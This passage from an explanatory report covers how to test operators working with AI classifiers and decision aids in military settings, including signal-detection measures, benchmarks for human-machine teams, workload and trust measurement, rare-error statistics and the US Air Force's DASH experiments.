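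Small tests are also a problem, because z has no finite value at 0% or 100%. A common fix is to add 0.5 to each count of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. An operator who finds all of 5 targets then gets a hit rate of 92%, while one who finds all of 50 gets 99%, so their d′ scores differ by almost a whole unit.

Sensitivity describes the final decision and leaves out how the operator treated the software. Two other measures, which Smith and colleagues used in their sonar experiment, cover that:

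- misuse = wrong cues accepted ÷ wrong cues seen
- disuse = correct cues rejected ÷ correct cues seen

Suppose an operator sees 40 correct cues and 10 wrong ones, and accepts 36 of the correct cues and 4 of the wrong ones. The operator has rejected 10% of the correct cues (disuse) and accepted 40% of the wrong ones (misuse). These errors don't show in the overall acceptance rate, which is 80%, the same as the share of cues that were correct.

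Neither measure covers targets the software failed to cue, so testers also need the operator's miss rate on those. A goal of 0% for both measures would be unrealistic, since even sensible reliance on the software produces some errors. The right benchmark is the best anyone could do with the same information.

### The best possible team and real ones

If the operator and the machine make independent errors and someone combines their evidence perfectly, the team's sensitivity is:

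team d′ = √(operator d′² + machine d′²)

An operator with a d′ of 1.5 and a machine with a d′ of 2.0 would together reach 2.5. If hostile and harmless tracks were equally common, the operator alone would be right about 77% of the time, the machine 84% and the team 89%.

The formula comes from weighting each source by how well it separates hostile from harmless tracks. In the model, operator and machine each give every track a score for how hostile it looks. Hostile tracks score higher than harmless ones by d′ on average, and each score varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. Multiplying each score by its source's d′ and adding the results gives an average gap between hostile and harmless tracks of 1.5² + 2.0², or 6.25. The standard deviation of the total is the square root of the same number, 2.5, because independent errors partly cancel out. Dividing 6.25 by 2.5 gives the team's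 d′ of 2.5.

The gain from pairing operator and machine depends heavily on their random errors being independent. If those errors had a correlation of 0.5, the best possible team would reach only about 2.1, barely better than the machine alone. This could easily happen when both work from the same blurred image. An operator with different evidence is therefore a useful partner for a classifier, even if that operator is less accurate on average.

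People fall well short of the benchmark even in very simple tasks. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, ran three experiments with about 40 people each, recruited at Flinders University in Australia. Participants judged whether an image made of blue and orange dots contained more of one colour or the other, when the true split was about 52 to 48. On some images, an aid gave its answer first. Participants knew that it was right 93% of the time, and after every image they learned whether their own answer had been right. The results of the first experiment were roughly:

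| | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| Participants alone | 84% |
| Participants with the aid | 90% |
| Aid alone | 93% |
| Best possible combination | 97% |

The aid helped, but participants using it made about three times as many errors as the best possible team would have. In all three experiments, their sensitivity (d′) was about 1 below the optimum. They also did slightly worse with the aid than the more sensitive of the two, usually the aid, would have done alone, though in the third experiment that difference could have been due to chance.

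Some obvious remedies did not work. In the first and third experiments, the aid gave its answer and a number for the strength of its evidence. In the second, it gave only its answer, and participants gained about as much from it as in the first. In the third, participants won or lost points for each answer but still fell just as far short.

Part of the gap is unavoidable when the aid answers only yes or no, because operators need to know how strong its evidence is to combine it perfectly with their own. In the second experiment, the participants' d′ was 0.98 below the full optimum but only 0.65 below the best possible with yes-or-no answers. A navy that uses the formula to judge operators should check that their displays show the strength of the aid's evidence, as the formula assumes.

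It is less clear why people lose so much. Overall, participants did about as well as someone who follows the aid on a random 93% of images and uses their own judgement on the rest. But their answers shifted towards the aid's much less than they would have under that strategy, so they were probably doing something else.

Other experiments have shown the same shortfall. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) reports highly inefficient teamwork between people and automation when people decided whether two faces matched. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, McCarley (2020) reports that people combined their judgements with an aid's much less efficiently than pairs of people combined theirs with each other.

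In *Leaving money on the table*, Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) tested 127 people with aids of varying reliability on tasks of varying difficulty. Participants fell furthest below the optimum when the aid was most reliable and the task was hardest. A navy that replaces a good classifier with an excellent one may therefore get only part of the improvement it paid for. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that aids below about 70–75% reliability can leave people worse off than no aid.

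Tests with dot images are a poor basis for deciding whether the navy should remove the operator, even if the machine alone beats the team, because participants had no evidence beyond the picture. Average accuracy also treats all mistakes alike. An operator who wrongly overrules the classifier on 30 fishing boats but stops it from labelling one airliner as hostile has made the team less accurate than the classifier alone, but may have saved several hundred lives. Testers can allow for this by assigning a weight to each kind of error before the test begins, much as Bayesian identification software does with its loss table.

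### Measuring workload, awareness and trust

A team can score well in a one-hour test while working at a pace nobody could sustain for a whole watch. Testers therefore also measure the operators' state, though each of the usual methods misses some things.

| Method | How it works | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) | After a task, operators rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration, usually from 0 to 100 | A short overload during a long, quiet watch |
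| Situation-awareness probes | Testers pause the simulation, usually hide the display, and ask about the tracks | Facts that operators would look up instead of remembering |
| Trust questionnaires | Operators rate statements such as "the system is reliable" | Whether they check the system's answers |
| Eye tracking | A camera records where operators look and for how long | Whether they understood what they looked at |
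| Heart, skin and brain measurements | Sensors record changes in the body during the task | Whether workload, stress, fatigue or something else caused a change |

The NASA-TLX workload questionnaire is easy to administer and widely used, but people fill it in from memory. Suppose an operator spends 55 minutes with almost nothing to do and 5 minutes overwhelmed by a raid. A score of 40 for the hour would describe neither period. Having the operator fill it in again right after the raid gives a better measure of workload during those 5 minutes.

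People can also misjudge how much software helps them. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes a study by the evaluation organisation METR in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had finished 20% faster. Coding tools have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown figure is out of date, but the developers' misjudgement is still a good reason not to accept operators' enthusiasm as evidence of speed.

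Awareness probes can change what they measure. An operator who has twice had to name the track nearest the ship will start watching for it. Varying the questions reduces this effect. Testers can also leave the display on and time the answer. This method gives credit to an operator who knows where to look, but the question still interrupts the work. Eye tracking avoids interruptions, but an operator can look at an altitude reading without taking it in.

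In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) gave 17 active-duty military aviators several cockpit-like tasks at once and let them hand tasks to automation that was 70% or 90% reliable. Questionnaires on the aviators' general attitude to technology and their trust after each trial did not predict how much they used the automation. The type of task mattered more, and they handed over tracking and fuel management most often. When their workload was high, they were also more likely to follow the software's prompts to switch the automation on.

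With 17 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate link between trust and use. Hartzler, a researcher at the training company CAE USA, did find such a link when participants reported their trust during the task. Those who reported high trust more often acted in line with it when choosing whether to accept, verify or reject the automation's output. The timing of the question may explain the difference, because a single rating at the end has to cover moments of both trust and doubt.

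Ranes and colleagues also found that aviators who used the automation more performed better but did not rate their workload lower. This suggests that neither workload nor performance should be used as a substitute for the other. They recommend measuring behaviour directly, for example how often operators delegate a task, override the software or respond to a prompt. Interpreting these counts requires knowing whether the automation was right, since leaving it alone is dangerous when it is wrong but good practice otherwise.

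Sensors could record workload continuously without questioning the operator, but their signals are hard to interpret. In *fNIRS, EEG, ECG, and GSR reveal an effect of complex, dynamically changing environments* (2025), Dybvik, Erichsen and colleagues measured 30 people, nearly all students, who played Tetris at different speeds while switching off alarms. Brain measurements distinguished the workloads, but heart and skin measurements hardly did. Blood-flow signals from the brain rose with workload up to a point and then fell, possibly because participants grew tired or gave up. A low reading could therefore come from an operator who has little to do or from one who is overwhelmed. Checking the number of tracks and the operator's response speed would usually distinguish the two.

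### Errors too rare to appear in a short test

Shooting at an airliner is so rare an error that a test in which it never happens can prove very little. If the true error rate were 1%, 300 independent trials would pass without an error about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). After 300 error-free trials, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. This upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials.

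| Independent trials without an error | Upper limit on the true error rate (95% confidence) |
| --- | --- |
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% |

A misidentification rate of 1% would be disastrous in a busy area. With the traffic the Oman control centre handled in 1988, it would mean about 76 misidentified airliners a month.

The evidence is even weaker on whether operators catch the machine's mistakes, because only mislabeled tracks give them a chance to do so. If a classifier mislabels 5% of 300 tracks, operators see only 15 wrong labels. Even if they reject all 15, the true rate at which they accept wrong labels could be as high as 18%.

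Trials by the same person are not fully independent. Suppose 10 operators do 30 trials each, and one in ten operators in the fleet accepts almost anything the software proposes. The test has a 35% chance of including no such operator, and its results would then overstate how well the fleet performs.

Testing the classifier and the operators in separate steps makes it possible to estimate how often they will make a rare error together, without having operators view thousands of tracks. Engineers can run the classifier by itself on a very large number of recorded tracks to measure how often it makes a dangerous error. Testers can then mix those errors with ordinary tracks and see how many the operators accept. If the classifier labels one airliner in 1,000 as hostile and operators accept 10% of those labels, the team will make that error about once in 10,000 airliners.

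The calculation depends on the accuracy of its second number. Operators become suspicious during a test with many wrong labels, and that caution may wear off at sea, as it may after training with a failing aid. The calculation also covers only mistakes that begin with the software. The false report of a military IFF reply on the Vincennes came from an operator, so an archive of classifier errors would not have contained it.

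### The US Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has been testing AI tools with serving operators since 2025 in two-week experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Companies and a military software team write the tools, often changing them from day to day, and air battle managers use them in simulated combat. The tools mostly recommend what to do about a target that someone has already identified, so the experiments provide more evidence about automated recommendations than about automated classification of tracks.

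Most of the published results come from Deb Henley, an Air Force public affairs writer. *Air Force Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming* (Henley, 2025) describes the first experiment, held in Las Vegas in April 2025 with American and Canadian battle managers. The software worked out which actions were possible, permissible and desirable against something on the battlefield. The battle managers worked through a scenario with their usual tools, and later through similar scenarios with the new software. Average decision time fell to about a seventh. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with about the same error rate.

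Practice probably contributed to the sevenfold change, though the change is too large for practice alone to explain. Everyone worked without the software first, so by the second phase they knew the kind of scenario and had spent time with the developers. Having half the teams start with the software would have separated the effect of practice from the effect of the software. If the software's error rate is "on par with human error" but it produces three times as many solutions, it may produce about three times as many wrong ones for someone to catch.

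In the second experiment, in the summer of 2025, teams of people matched weapons to targets, some with software and some without. Henley, in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that the software answered in under ten seconds, generated 30 times as many options as people did, and was about as accurate. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 per problem, which would take a person 50 minutes to look through at ten seconds each.

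Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force, whose team led the series, gave more modest figures in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He recalled that the software produced 10 options in about 8 seconds, while the operators produced 3 in 16 minutes. Not all of the software's options were viable, he said. One kind of mistake was to propose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. The two accounts may count options differently, but operators would have far more to check with a thirtyfold increase in options than with a threefold one.

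In the third experiment, in September 2025, operators from the United States, Canada and Britain drew up complete plans of action. Henley (2026) reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took about 19 minutes and that 48% of their plans were viable. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the plans from the best tool were viable.

The 97% figure is for the best of several tools, while the 48% figure is for people in general, so the comparison favors the software. The gap is still big enough to suggest a real advantage at this task. Weather is a more serious concern. The simulation could not fully include it, so staff introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. A few months earlier, Claude had said that the software did not account for bad weather. Even at 97%, a set of ten plans would have about a one-in-four chance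 of containing at least one that was not viable, if the failures were independent.

In May 2026, the Air Force combined the three functions in a larger experiment. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, the first tool in the chain also identified and categorised objects, which makes it more like a classifier. Chaining tools can multiply errors. If each of three tools were right 90% of the time and none corrected another's mistakes, all three steps would be right only 73% of the time.

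In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026), one captain said that five or six tasks could now be done in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken the week before. The captain had also had a week's practice by then. The programme's director told DefenseScoop that analysis was still under way and reported only that early trends matched the previous experiments.

Another experiment, in July 2026, compared runs with and without the companies' tools, using scenarios in which the rules of engagement changed partway through. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* quotes the lead researcher as saying that a well-designed team of people and machines can free up operators' mental capacity, but gives no figures. A photograph in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* shows specialists analysing workload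 data, so measurements exist.

The DASH experiments have two strengths, in that the participants do this work for a living and most of the experiments include a comparison without the software. However, the public accounts lack details an outsider would need to judge the results, such as the number of operators and trials, how much results varied, and whether the people judging a plan knew who or what had produced it. They also omit how often operators accepted a recommendation that was not viable. Without that figure, the experiments show that software can supply options quickly, but not how well battle managers filter out the bad ones.

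### What official policy requires

Official policy calls for testing and training but sets no acceptable rate of operator error. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, revised in 2023, requires realistic operational testing and an interface that trained operators can readily understand and that gives clear feedback on the system's status. These rules also cover weapons whose software only cues or prioritises targets for a person. A display that hid an IFF fault from the crew, as happened on the Gettysburg, would be hard to reconcile with them. NATO's 2021 AI strategy similarly commits its members to testing AI within well-defined uses throughout a system's life.

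The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and Britain has endorsed, explicitly mentions automation bias. Governments that endorse it undertake to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and be less prone to this bias. The declaration is not legally binding, and a government could cite a training course as compliance without testing whether the course changed anyone's behaviour.

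None of these documents sets a maximum for misuse, disuse or missed targets that the software did not cue, so a test office that wants a pass mark has to choose its own. It might require that operators accept no more than one wrong "hostile" label in 20, and that a crew miss fewer attackers with the classifier than without it.
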